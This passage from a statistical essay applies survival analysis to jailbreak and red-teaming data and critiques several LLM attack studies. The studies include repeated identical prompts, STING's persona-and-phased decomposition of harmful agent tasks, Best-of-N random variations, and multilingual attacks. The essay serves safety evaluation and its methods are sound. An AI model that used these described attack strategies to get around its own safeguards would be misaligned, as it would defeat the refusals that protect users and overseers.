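Greenwood's formula also simplifies. Each term equals $1/(r_j-d_j) - 1/r_j$, so the terms sum to $1/(N-D) - 1/N$ and the variance becomes $\hat S(1-\hat S)/N$, the usual formula for a proportion. The restricted mean becomes the average effort, with each unbroken target counted at the cap. *Fair ASR*, by He and colleagues, reports this quantity as the average number of target calls.

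With equal budgets, therefore, replacing success rates with Kaplan-Meier estimates removes no bias. The curve shows how quickly the breaks came, but a simple count of breaks over time would show that too.

The success rate and the Kaplan-Meier estimate differ when something other than a success ends a test early. Human testers stop after different lengths of time, and automated runs crash. Budgets can also become unequal after testing, when a person overturns an automated judge's flag and the session becomes right-censored.

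### Ten identical tries

In *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, Topol (2026) tested three small open models on 60 harmful prompts, 20 from each of three HarmBench categories. Each model received each prompt up to ten times with identical wording, because models usually vary their answers. Testing on a prompt stopped early only if a judge model scored a reply as a jailbreak, so every prompt had the same maximum number of attempts.

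| Model and category | Prompts | Success rate | $\hat S(5)$ | $\hat S(10)$ | Reported median | Median from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, all | 60 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 | not reached |
| General harm | 20 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 2 | not reached |
| Illegal activities | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 | not reached |
| Misinformation | 20 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 7 | not reached |
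| Phi-3 Mini, all | 60 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 | 6 to 10 |
| General harm | 20 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 2 | 6 to 10 |
| Illegal activities | 20 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 2 | not reached |
| Misinformation | 20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 5 or less |
| Qwen 3, all | 60 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 | not reached |
| General harm | 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none | not reached |
| Illegal activities | 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4 | not reached |
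| Misinformation | 20 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 8 | not reached |

In every row, $\hat S(10)$ is one minus the success rate, as the proof requires.

The reported medians are a different matter. Topol describes them as coming from the Kaplan-Meier curves, but Llama 3.2 cannot have a median of 2 if 90% of its prompts survived all ten tries. The 2 can only be a median among the six prompts that broke. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% of prompts were still unbroken after five tries and 48% after ten, so its median lies somewhere from the sixth try to the tenth. (The last column of the table works this out for each row.)

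The median number of tries among successful tests can be very misleading when few tests succeed. Topol compares a median of 7 tries for Llama 3.2 on misinformation prompts with 8 for Qwen 3 and 1 for Phi-3 Mini. Llama's median comes from a single prompt, which succeeded on the seventh try, and Qwen's comes from only three prompts.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) also reports an impossible median. It describes 84,540 simulations in which an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or hold out for a larger one. The event was taking the small reward. The reported median time is 17 steps, but 82.4% of runs held out to the end, so the survival curve never came close to one half. The restricted mean of 16.47 steps also looks slightly too low, because the runs that held out would alone contribute $0.824 \times 20 = 16.48$ steps.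 The paper probably numbers the steps from 0 to 19, so the last one counts as 19.

To compare his models, Topol uses the *log-rank test*, which asks whether two groups could have the same hazard throughout. At each break time, it works out how many of the breaks would fall in the first group if every unbroken target were equally likely to break. With $r_{1j}$ targets at risk in that group and $r_j$ in total, the expected number is $E_j = d_j r_{1j}/r_j$. The test adds up the differences between the observed numbers $O_j$ and the expected ones:

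$$\chi^2 = \frac{\left[\sum_j (O_j - E_j)\right]^2}{\sum_j V_j}, \qquad V_j = d_j\,\frac{r_{1j}}{r_j}\left(1-\frac{r_{1j}}{r_j}\right)\frac{r_j-d_j}{r_j-1}.$$

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. Because all the budgets are equal, we can also run an ordinary chi-squared test on the success rates, which ignores timing, and see whether the log-rank test adds anything:

| Comparison, all 60 prompts | Log-rank statistic | Chi-squared on success rates |
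|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini | 24.9 | 24.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini and Qwen 3 | 31.2 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The conclusions are the same. Phi-3 Mini is clearly the easiest to break, and 60 prompts are too few to separate the other two.

Topol also finds a significant difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 3 on general harm prompts (statistic 4.338, p = 0.037). Llama had four breaks and Qwen had none. If the four came on different tries, the expected number for Llama is $20/40 + 19/39 + 18/38 + 17/37 = 1.92$ and the variance is 1.00, so the statistic is $2.08^2/1.00 = 4.33$, very close to Topol's value. I would not read much into this difference, because the p-value relies on a large-sample approximation and there were only four breaks. If we scattered four breaks at random over the 40 tests, all four would land on the same model 10.6% of the time. This was also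 one of nine category-level comparisons, and the p-value was not adjusted for that.

The timing does add information for Phi-3 Mini, because its 52% success rate doesn't show that most of the prompts that broke did so early. Of its 60 prompts, 26 broke in the first five tries, and only 5 of the remaining 34 broke in the next five. Topol interprets the early peak as a window in which the safeguards weaken. Alternatively, some prompts may be much easier than others and have broken first, as the next section discusses.

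Judge errors are a bigger worry for the two robust models. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels on 17% of a separate set of 749 replies. Qwen 3 had 4 breaks in nearly 600 tries, so a judge that wrongly flagged about 0.7% of its replies could have produced all 4 breaks.

Topol lists non-informative censoring as an assumption that could fail if the number of attempts is related to difficulty. It can't fail that way in this experiment, because every unbroken prompt got exactly ten tries.

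### Counting strategies instead of tries

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies the same tools to agents that can use software. In its automated red-teaming system, STING, one language model writes a strategy consisting of an innocent-looking persona and a plan that splits a harmful task into phases. A second model plays the persona in conversation with the target agent. Two judge models check each reply, one for refusals and the other for whether the agent has completed the current phase. Completing every phase counts as a jailbreak.

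The tasks come from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests for agents. Its public test set has 44 behaviours, each in four variants, for 176 prompts. STING tries up to ten strategies per prompt, each with up to ten turns, and moves to the next prompt as soon as one succeeds. Time here is the number of strategies tried. Talokar and colleagues plot $1 - \hat S(s)$, which they call a discovery curve, to show the estimated share of prompts broken within the first $s$ strategies.

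Budgets are equal here too, so each model's curve ends at its attack success rate. In English, these rates were 85% for Qwen3-Next, about 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and about 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models kept the same order across different numbers of strategies, so a smaller budget would not have changed the ranking.

Talokar and colleagues summarise each curve with a measure they call Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery:

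$$\mathrm{RMJD}(S_{\max}) = \sum_{s=1}^{S_{\max}} \left(1 - \hat S(s)\right).$$

With ten strategies, a prompt contributes 10 points if it breaks on the first, 1 if it breaks on the tenth, and 0 if it never breaks. RMJD is the average over all prompts. It is useful for comparing models with similar final success rates, since it is higher for the one that breaks sooner. But very different models can have the same RMJD. A model that breaks at the first strategy on half the prompts and never breaks on the rest scores 5, and so does a model that always breaks on the sixth strategy. It therefore makes sense to report the final success rate alongside RMJD, much as Kaplan and Meier recommend giving the share that survives to the limit alongside a restricted mean.

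#### Four variants of the same behaviour

The confidence intervals treat the 176 prompts as independent. But the four variants of a behaviour ask for the same thing, with more or less detail and with or without hints about which tools to use. An agent that refuses one variant is probably more likely to refuse the others.

If the outcomes of a behaviour's four variants have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the success rate is $1 + 3\rho$ times what the formula for independent outcomes gives. At $\rho = 0.5$, the intervals should be about 1.6 times as wide. If the variants always had the same outcome, there would be only 44 independent observations, and the intervals should be twice as wide. For Qwen3-Next, the margin of 5 percentage points would then become 10.

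The true figure is somewhere in between because the variants differ. For example, GPT-5.1 broke on about 50% of prompts without tool hints and 39% with them. The 41-point gap between Qwen3-Next and GPT-5.1 would still be statistically significant after any correction, but the gap of 8 or 9 points between DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash might not be. A simple fix is to calculate the intervals by resampling whole behaviours, keeping each behaviour's four variants together.

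#### Strategies cut off at turn ten

A strategy that has not completed its phases by turn ten counts as a failure, even if the agent was cooperating and had one phase left. If time were measured in turns within a strategy, that strategy would be right-censored at turn ten.

The discovery curve is still correct if the event is defined as "a strategy succeeds within ten turns", but the hazard per strategy depends on the turn limit. With twenty turns, some strategies now scored as failures would succeed, and the whole curve could rise. Results from tests with different turn limits are therefore not comparable, even if both tests allowed ten strategies.

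The number of turns also varies between strategies. A successful strategy may need only three or four, while a failed one appears to use all ten because the attacker keeps retrying the current phase. Recording the total number of turns up to the first jailbreak would measure time to failure more finely without running any more turns. It would also let an analyst separate strategies that ended in repeated refusals from those that ran out of turns.

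#### Hazard ratios by language

Talokar and colleagues also ran the attacks in six languages other than English on three of the models. To compare languages they used the *Cox model*, a regression for hazards:

$$h(t \mid x) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}.$$

Here $x$ is, for example, 1 for Telugu and 0 for English. The baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ can have any shape, and $e^{\beta}$ is the *hazard ratio*. A ratio of 2 means that, at every point on the time scale, the attack breaks the remaining unbroken prompts at twice the rate in Telugu as in English.

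The model can leave $h_0$ unspecified because of how it estimates $\beta$. At each break, it takes the targets still at risk and calculates the probability that the one that broke would be the one to do so:

$$\frac{e^{\beta x_i}}{\sum_{j \in R_i} e^{\beta x_j}},$$

where $R_i$ is the set at risk when target $i$ broke. The baseline hazard appears in the top and the bottom and cancels. The estimate of $\beta$ is the value that makes the product of these probabilities largest. Unbroken targets contribute by being in the risk sets until they stop.

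Some harmful tasks are harder to get than others, so Talokar and colleagues give each one its own baseline. The model then compares languages only within the same task. These are the 95% intervals for the hazard ratios relative to English:

| Language | Qwen3-Next | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.76–1.20 | 0.73–1.38 | 0.84–1.29 |
| French | 0.95–1.44 | 0.84–1.53 | 1.04–1.64 |
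| Ukrainian | 0.73–1.16 | 0.83–1.65 | 1.11–1.79 |
| Hindi | 0.62–0.98 | 0.98–1.95 | 0.94–1.58 |
| Urdu | 0.80–1.35 | 0.79–1.47 | 1.18–2.08 |
| Telugu | 0.44–0.74 | 0.87–1.69 | 0.72–1.37 |

Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1, whereas only about one interval would be expected to do so by chance. In those five, Qwen3-Next was harder to break in Hindi and Telugu, while Gemini 3 Flash was easier to break in French, Ukrainian and Urdu. Earlier studies of chatbots found that models were less safe in languages with less training data, but Talokar and colleagues conclude that this pattern does not carry over consistently to agents. Judge errors probably don't explain the result, because the two judges agreed well with human annotators across all seven languages.

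The Telugu results show what timing can add to success rates. By the tenth strategy, attacks had succeeded against Qwen3-Next on 80% of prompts in Telugu and 85% in English, a small difference. But the hazard ratio is around 0.57 (the middle of its interval on a log scale), which suggests that the Telugu attacks took noticeably more strategies to succeed.

The two figures are not fully consistent. If the hazard ratio were 0.57 for the prompts as a whole, the 15% still unbroken in English would imply $0.148^{0.57}$, or 34%, still unbroken in Telugu, but the actual figure was 20%. Part of the reason may be that the model compares languages within each task, and a within-task hazard ratio usually moves closer to 1 when easy and hard tasks are pooled. Telugu may also have slowed the attacks mainly in the early strategies, which would violate the model's assumption that the ratio is constant.

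Royston and Parmar argue that a single hazard ratio is misleading when hazards are not proportional, because its value depends on how long the study runs. In *Fair ASR*, the TAP jailbreak method started ahead of Best-of-N and ended behind it, so a hazard ratio between the two would depend on the cap. The log-rank test can miss such a difference, since an early surplus of breaks can cancel a later shortfall. Royston and Parmar recommend comparing restricted means instead, which are valid whatever the shapes of the curves. The result still depends on the limit $L$, so testers should choose it before they see the data.

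There is another difficulty when the clock has only ten possible values. In discrete time a hazard is a probability, so a baseline of 0.6 can't double. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this by using logistic regression, with a separate intercept $\alpha_t$ for each step:

$$\log\frac{h(t)}{1-h(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta x.$$

This keeps every hazard between 0 and 1, and $e^\beta$ becomes an odds ratio. When the hazard per step is small, the two models give nearly the same answer.

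Talokar and colleagues also consider an attacker who can choose the language, and count a prompt as broken if an attack succeeds in any of its seven language versions. This raises the success rate from 44% in English to 77% for GPT-5.1, and from 60% to 82% for Gemini 3 Flash. But the combined rate is based on up to 70 strategy runs per prompt instead of 10. Running the same ten plans seven times in English would probably have produced some of the increase, and that comparison is needed to show how much is due to language.

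## Hazard models and prediction beyond the attack budget

The Kaplan-Meier curve for the ten red-team sessions stops at hour 10, with an estimated 43% of targets still unbroken. A real attacker may keep going for weeks. To estimate how such an attacker would do, we need a formula for the hazard that extends past the last observation, and we can't check that part of the formula against the data.

### Constant, rising and falling hazards

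The simplest option is a constant hazard, as used earlier. It gives the geometric model, $S(k) = (1-p)^k$, when time is measured in attempts, and the exponential model, $S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, when it is measured in hours. For the ten sessions, the fitted rate of 0.08 per hour (4 breaks in 50 hours) gives a median of $\ln 2/0.08 = 8.7$ hours, close to the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 8, and implies that 55% of sessions are broken by hour 10.

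The exponential model also predicts that 96% of sessions would break by hour 40, although no session ran past hour 10. This prediction assumes that a target which has resisted ten hours of attack is as likely to break in the next hour as one nobody has attacked yet.

The Weibull model lets the hazard rise or fall with effort. It has a scale $b$ and a shape $m$:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/b)^m}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{m}{b}\left(\frac{t}{b}\right)^{m-1}.$$

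The hazard rises if $m$ is above 1, falls if $m$ is below 1, and is constant if $m = 1$. Predicting beyond the data means assuming that this trend continues forever.

For the ten sessions, the best fit is $m = 1.32$ and $b = 10.6$ hours, so the fitted hazard rises slowly. This fit predicts that 60% of sessions break by hour 10 and 99.7% by hour 40. The evidence for the rise is negligible, though. Twice the gain in log-likelihood over the exponential model is 0.39, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level.

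### How mixing makes the hazard fall

The hazard of a whole group can fall even when nothing about any target or attacker changes.

Suppose half of the targets break with probability 0.2 on each attempt and the other half with probability 0.002. The easy targets break early and leave the risk set, so hard targets make up a growing share of those that remain.

| Attempts so far | Still unbroken | Easy targets among the unbroken | Hazard on the next attempt |
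|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.101 |
| 5 | 66% | 25% | 0.051 |
| 10 | 54% | 10% | 0.022 |
| 20 | 49% | 1% | 0.004 |
| 100 | 41% | 0% | 0.002 |

Suppose a tester stops after ten attempts, when 46% of targets have broken, and fits a constant hazard to that figure. The fitted hazard is 5.9% per attempt, which predicts that 99.8% of targets will have broken by attempt 100, but the true figure is 59%.

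In Topol's results for Phi-3 Mini, the average hazard peaked early, falling from 10.7% per try in the first five tries to 3.1% in the next five. The wording never changed, so if each try was a fresh conversation, a given prompt's chance of breaking was the same on every try. The drop is too big to be plausibly due to chance, so differences between prompts are the likely explanation.

Statisticians call an unobserved multiplier on a target's hazard its *frailty*. Real targets come in more than two types, so models usually let the hazard vary smoothly. In the *beta-geometric model*, each target has its own constant probability $\theta$ of breaking per attempt, and $\theta$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Averaging $(1-\theta)^N$ over that distribution gives

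$$S(N) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)\,\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\beta)\,\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The hazard at attempt $k$ is much simpler:

$$h_k = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta+k-1}.$$

The hazard falls with every attempt. For large $N$, the share of targets still unbroken follows a power law, roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies that share by about $10^{-\alpha}$. The value of $\alpha$ depends on how many targets have a per-attempt success probability $\theta$ close to zero, and short tests provide very little information about those targets.

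The beta-geometric model assumes that every target breaks eventually. A *cure model* allows for targets that never do. The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and will not relapse however long a study follows them. If a share $\pi$ of targets is unbreakable and the rest have survival function $S_0$, then

$$S(N) = \pi + (1-\pi)\,S_0(N),$$

and the curve levels off at $\pi$.

Very hard targets are easily mistaken for unbreakable ones. In the two-type example, the unbroken share falls only from 49% after 20 attempts to 47% after 30, which looks like a plateau. A cure model fitted at that point would probably classify nearly half of the targets as unbreakable, even though 93% of targets break within 1,000 attempts.

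Both models can fit the two known points on the Phi-3 Mini curve exactly. The beta-geometric model does so with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.86$. The cure model, with a constant hazard for the breakable prompts, does so with $\pi = 0.46$.

| Model | Broken by try 5 | By try 10 | By try 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 43% | 52% | unknown |
| Constant hazard, matched at try 10 | 30% | 52% | 99.9% |
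| Beta-geometric | 43% | 52% | 72% |
| Cure model | 43% | 52% | 54% |

The constant-hazard model already fails to fit the curve at try 5. The other two models fit everything we know about the curve, but their predictions for try 100 differ by 18 points.

### Forecasts from repeated sampling

Researchers have tested such forecasts on automated attacks that make thousands of independent attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran up to 10,000 random variations of each of 159 harmful requests against text models. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% of requests had succeeded by attempt 100 and 78% by attempt 10,000. A constant hazard fitted to the result at attempt 100 would have predicted practically 100% by attempt 10,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts cut the share of requests that had not yet succeeded by only about 39%.

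To forecast, they fitted a curve to the attack success rate (ASR) after $N$ attempts:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = a N^{-b}.$$

Forecasts of the success rate at 10,000 attempts, based on only the first 1,000, had an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that with enough attempts the method may eventually break any request, although they call for more work to confirm it. The fitted curve can't support that suggestion, because the right-hand side goes to zero as $N$ grows, which sends the predicted success rate to 100% whatever the data. Some observed curves flattened out, which Hughes and colleagues attribute to people overturning some of the automated judge's flags after sampling had stopped. Those requests were right-censored at the flagged attempt, so the plateau is weak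 evidence about whether they could be broken.

The paper also compares how hard each request was on different models, ranking requests by the number of attempts needed to break them and putting all the unbroken ones jointly last. This is reasonable when every request has the same cap, because an unbroken request must then need more attempts than any broken one. The ranking would fail if the caps differed, since a request abandoned after 50 attempts might still be easier than one that broke on attempt 200. The rank correlations between most pairs of models were 0.6 to 0.8, so some requests are harder on almost every model, and this kind of variation makes a pooled hazard fall.

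*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its forecasting method, SABER, on the beta-geometric model. The tests keep sampling each request after the first break and count the successes, $k_i$ out of $n$ attempts. This count gives more information than the time of the first break. Two requests that both break on the first attempt have the same break time, but one may break 90 times in 100 attempts and the other only once.

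The likelihood of the counts gives an estimate of $\alpha$. The forecast then starts from the unbroken share observed at $n$ attempts and extends it along the power law:

$$\hat S(N) = \hat S(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat\alpha}.$$

They tested three attacks on two models with two judges, using 159 requests. For each request they collected 10,000 real outcomes, drew 100 of them as the small test, and predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts. These are four of the twelve combinations, all with the same judge, in percent:

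| Attack and target | Actual at 1,000 | Naive forecast | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2 | 63.4 | 74.3 |
| Random text variations, GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6 | 77.2 | 89.4 |
| Random text variations, Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6 | 81.1 | 96.4 |
| Jailbreak-R1, Llama-3.1-8B | 98.7 | 86.5 | 96.4 |

Over all twelve, the average error was 1.66 points for SABER and 12.04 for the naive forecast. The naive forecast treats each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It therefore gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts zero probability of success at any budget, which is the same mistake as scoring an unbroken session as secure.

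The errors look larger as a share of the requests that remain unbroken. For random text variations on GPT-4.1-mini, SABER predicted that 10.6% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts, and 7.4% did. It underestimated the success rate in nine of the twelve combinations and overestimated it in two, and Feng and colleagues list the tendency to underestimate as an open problem. The beta distribution passed their goodness-of-fit tests in nine of twelve cases.

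They also tried giving requests unequal budgets, averaging 50 attempts. For random text variations on GPT-4.1-mini, their method predicted a 78.3% success rate at 200 attempts. The actual rate was 83.3%, and a naive forecast gave 63.3%. However, the budgets were random, so the stopping points did not depend on difficulty, as they would if human testers gave up on hard requests.

The fitted $\alpha$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. At 0.16, ten times as many attempts leave 69% of the unbroken requests still unbroken, and at 0.81 they leave 15%. (The paper's discussion of target budgets has this backwards where it associates a small $\alpha$ with fast growth in risk.)

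For a fixed total number of attempts, their simulations support testing many requests with few attempts each. With 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of $\alpha$ was most precise at about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. That advice depends on the beta distribution being right. Ten attempts per request can be enough to estimate $\alpha$ precisely but provide almost no information about requests that break once in a thousand attempts, and those requests dominate the forecast.

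#### When the power law bends

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there is no fixed power law. His "trap model" comes from the physics of glasses. Each attempt has to get over a barrier, whose height depends on the prompt and on the random variation applied to it, and the chance of success falls exponentially with that height. With one reply per variation, the part that matters for forecasting is how the average success probability $p$ varies across prompts. In the trap model, $\log p$ approximately follows a normal distribution. If it has mean $-\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the local exponent, meaning the slope of the survival curve when both axes are logarithmic, grows with the budget. For large $N$ it is roughly

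$$\nu(N) \approx \frac{\log N - \mu}{\sigma^2}.$$

The beta-geometric model instead has a fixed exponent $\alpha$ at large $N$. A beta distribution contains a larger share of extremely hard prompts, so the model predicts that more prompts will survive a long attack. This could explain why SABER tends to underestimate success rates.

To test the model, Biroli attacked two small Qwen2.5 models with 400 harmful prompts. He fitted it to 100 variations of each prompt, with 300 replies to each variation, and then ran a separate attack with 10,000 variations and one reply each. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Beyond the fitted range, the trap model's error in the share of prompts still unbroken was 0.09 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 1.2. The beta model's errors were 0.22 and 0.29, factors of 1.7 and 1.9.

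Those factors may overstate the importance of the difference. On the 3-billion-parameter model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and separated only when the unbroken share was below 0.001. Below that share, fewer than half a prompt out of 400 remains unbroken on average, so both models predict that practically every prompt breaks. The comparison matters more with stricter judging, which left up to 43 of the 400 prompts unbroken after 10,000 attempts. The trap model was also more accurate under stricter judging.

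At very large budgets, the measured curve becomes exponential. A test set of $P$ prompts has survival

$$S(N) = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}(1-p_i)^N,$$

and eventually only the term for the hardest prompt matters. In the two-type example, the hazard likewise settles at 0.002 once the easy targets are gone. Biroli concludes that the exponential tail is consistent with an effect of the finite test set, since a larger set would usually contain harder prompts. When he took random subsets of the prompts, the change came later in larger subsets, as this explanation predicts.

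The main judge may also have affected the shape of the tail. It flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe, but in a blind audit people agreed with only 14% of its flags on the 3-billion-parameter model. False alarms therefore made up almost 4% of all replies. The hardest prompts had logged success rates of around 1%, so all of their "breaks" could have been false alarms. With the stricter HarmBench judge, the fitted change to an exponential tail comes at about 20,000 attempts, which is more than the experiment ran.

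The trap model's fit keeps prompts that never broke as censored observations. Dropping prompts with fewer than three successes instead leaves 80 of the 100 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B and makes Llama-3.1-8B look about twice as easy to break, with a typical success probability of 13% per attempt instead of 6%.

All these forecasts assume independent attempts that use the same procedure. They don't cover attackers who adjust to each reply, and Biroli explicitly excludes iterative attacks such as PAIR. He tested only open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Feng and colleagues left out the most expensive frontier models, so the forecasts are least tested on the systems where jailbreaks are rarest.

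### Covariates that grow with survival

So far the hazard has depended only on effort, but regression models can also make it depend on what happens during a conversation. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) analysed 36,951 conversation turns from nine language models. Each conversation started with a question that the model answered correctly, followed by up to eight messages pressing it to change its answer. The event was the first wrong answer, and conversations with no wrong answer by round 8 were right-censored.

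They compared three kinds of model. The Cox model, as before, multiplies the hazard. A random survival forest averages many decision trees and assumes no formula. An *accelerated failure time* model stretches or shrinks time itself:

$$\log T = \beta x + \sigma\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random. If raising a covariate $x$ by one unit gives $e^\beta = 2$, every conversation takes twice as long to fail. The distribution of $\varepsilon$ determines the shape of the curve. One choice gives the Weibull model, and a normal distribution gives the log-normal model, whose hazard rises and then falls.

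The main covariates in Li and colleagues' *Time-To-Inconsistency* measure "drift", the distance in meaning between prompts, computed by another language model. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the size of the latest jump, and cumulative drift is the sum of all jumps so far. Large jumps were associated with early failure. High cumulative drift was associated with survival, with time to failure longer by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6 depending on the language model. Li and colleagues call cumulative drift "genuinely protective" and suggest in the ICLR 2026 abstract that conversations which survive several shifts have adapted.

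But cumulative drift can only go up, and only while a conversation lasts. Suppose every jump adds 0.3 to the total, every conversation has a 20% chance of failing in each round, and drift has no effect on failure. A conversation that fails in round 2 ends with a total of 0.3, and one that survives all eight rounds ends with 2.1. If we split the conversations at a total of 1, every low-drift conversation fails by round 4 and every high-drift conversation gets past it, so high drift would seem to prevent early failure.

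Medical researchers call this immortal time bias. Shin, Kim and colleagues define it in *Immortal Time Bias Prevalence and Influence on Estimates in Systematic Reviews* as an error from misclassifying or excluding time intervals. Patients who receive a treatment late must have lived long enough to get it, so a careless comparison credits the treatment with time they had already survived.

The accelerated failure time models are exposed to this bias because they use one set of drift values to explain the length of the whole conversation. Their scores are also suspiciously good. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between predicted survival and the observed outcome. For the log-normal model, it rose to 0.265 at round 4 and then fell to 0.000 at round 8. Of the 140 test conversations in the paper's monitoring experiment, 52 lasted all eight rounds, so a true score of zero would require the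 model to predict almost exactly which ones. The drift totals may have revealed how long each conversation lasted, or the scoring may have left out conversations censored at round 8, in which case a model could score perfectly by predicting that every conversation fails.

The Cox model is safer because it compares conversations at the same round, when all of them have had the same number of jumps. But selection can still make accumulated drift look protective. Suppose half of the conversations are sturdy and half are fragile. A large jump breaks 10% of the sturdy ones and 50% of the fragile ones, while a small jump breaks 5% and 10%. All the surviving conversations then face a large jump in the next round. It breaks 24% of those whose first jump was large and 29% of those whose first jump was small. The conversations with more accumulated drift do better only because their first jump removed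 more of the fragile ones.

The baseline Cox model includes a frailty term to deal with this. Since each conversation can fail only once, the data don't directly show which ones were fragile, and the correction relies heavily on the assumed gamma distribution of frailty. The version that estimates drift effects separately for each language model has no frailty term. The Cox and accelerated failure time results agree, which Li and colleagues treat as evidence against a statistical artefact, but both methods could be wrong in the same direction.

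It is also unclear what drift measures here. *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), which introduced the benchmark, uses stock follow-up messages that are either repeated or sent in a random order. The question under discussion never changes. The jumps between follow-ups are zero when the same message is repeated, and when the order is random, cumulative drift mostly reflects which messages have been sent so far. The covariates don't include the type of message, so a large jump may partly reflect a more persuasive message.

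One result suggests that cumulative drift is not protective. The paper describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and that group had a median survival of 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. But the description may be a mistake, and the group may instead be the quarter with the highest predicted risk.

A fairer test would take only the conversations that were still consistent after round 3 and see whether their total drift over those three rounds predicts failure from round 4 on. Including the type of message as a covariate would help separate the effect of drift from the effect of what the user said. The selection problem would remain unless researchers randomly assigned large and small early jumps and compared all the conversations, including those that failed early.

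### Choosing between models that fit equally well

A good fit within the attack budget isn't enough to decide which forecast beyond it to believe. We can fit four models to the ten sessions. The cure model assumes that 30% of targets never break. In the mixed model, each session has its own constant hazard, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean $\lambda$, so $S(t) = 1/(1+\lambda t)$.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Broken by hour 10 | Broken by hour 40 |
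|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | −13.91 | 60% | 99.7% |
| Exponential | −14.10 | 55% | 96% |
| Cure, 30% unbreakable | −14.25 | 50% | 70% |
| Mixed exponential | −14.33 | 49% | 79% |

The observed data are only about 1.5 times as likely under the best-fitting model as under the worst. The models' predictions differ by 11 points at hour 10 and by 30 at hour 40. The Akaike information criterion, a common score for choosing models, wouldn't help much, because it depends only on the fit to the observed data and a penalty for extra parameters.

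Holding back the later attempts is more informative. An analyst with 1,000 attempts per target can fit each model to the first 100 and see which best predicts the other 900. Holding back a random set of targets instead tests whether the model works on new targets at the same budget. Biroli did both, fitting the models to half of the prompts and predicting survival of the other half at much larger budgets. Under the stricter judging, the trap model again beat the beta model.

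Even then, a model that forecasts well from 100 attempts to 1,000 may not do so from 1,000 to 100,000, because the second forecast depends on harder targets. If several models pass the test but disagree at the budget of interest, it makes sense to report the whole range of their predictions. Davidov and colleagues are more cautious. Because unsafe outputs may not appear within any feasible budget, they aim for a calibrated lower bound on the number of responses before the first unsafe one, instead of estimating the full time to failure.

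Any further testing is best done on targets that are still unbroken, because the models make different predictions about them. For Phi-3 Mini, 29 prompts survived ten tries. If Topol gave each of them up to 90 more, the cure model predicts about 1 further break, the beta-geometric model about 12, and the constant-hazard model all 29. Distinguishing the three would take at most 2,610 extra tries. A team that can't continue with every unbroken target should pick some at random, because choosing the ones that seem close to breaking would make the rest look easier than they are.

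## What a test with no failures shows

When nobody breaks the target, every observation is right-censored and the usual estimates are not useful. The Kaplan-Meier curve stays at 1 throughout, and Greenwood's formula gives a standard error of zero because it has no breaks to add up. Under a constant-hazard model, the likelihood is $e^{-\lambda E}$, where $E$ is the total exposure (everyone's hours added together), and it is largest when the hazard $\lambda$ is zero. Taken literally, these results mean that the target will certainly never break.

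It is more useful to ask how high the hazard could be before a clean test became surprising. If we call a result surprising when it had less than a 5% chance of happening, the limit is where

$$e^{-\lambda E} = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{E} = \frac{2.996}{E}.$$

The 95% upper bound on the hazard is therefore about 3 divided by the total exposure, which statisticians call the rule of three.

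We can also count units instead of hours. If each of $n$ independent attackers has a probability $p$ of breaking the target within the budget, the chance that none of them does is $(1-p)^n$, and the exact bound is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 100 attackers this gives 3.0%, close to 3 divided by 100. For five attackers it gives 45%, where the shortcut would give 60%.

### A thousand hours in two designs

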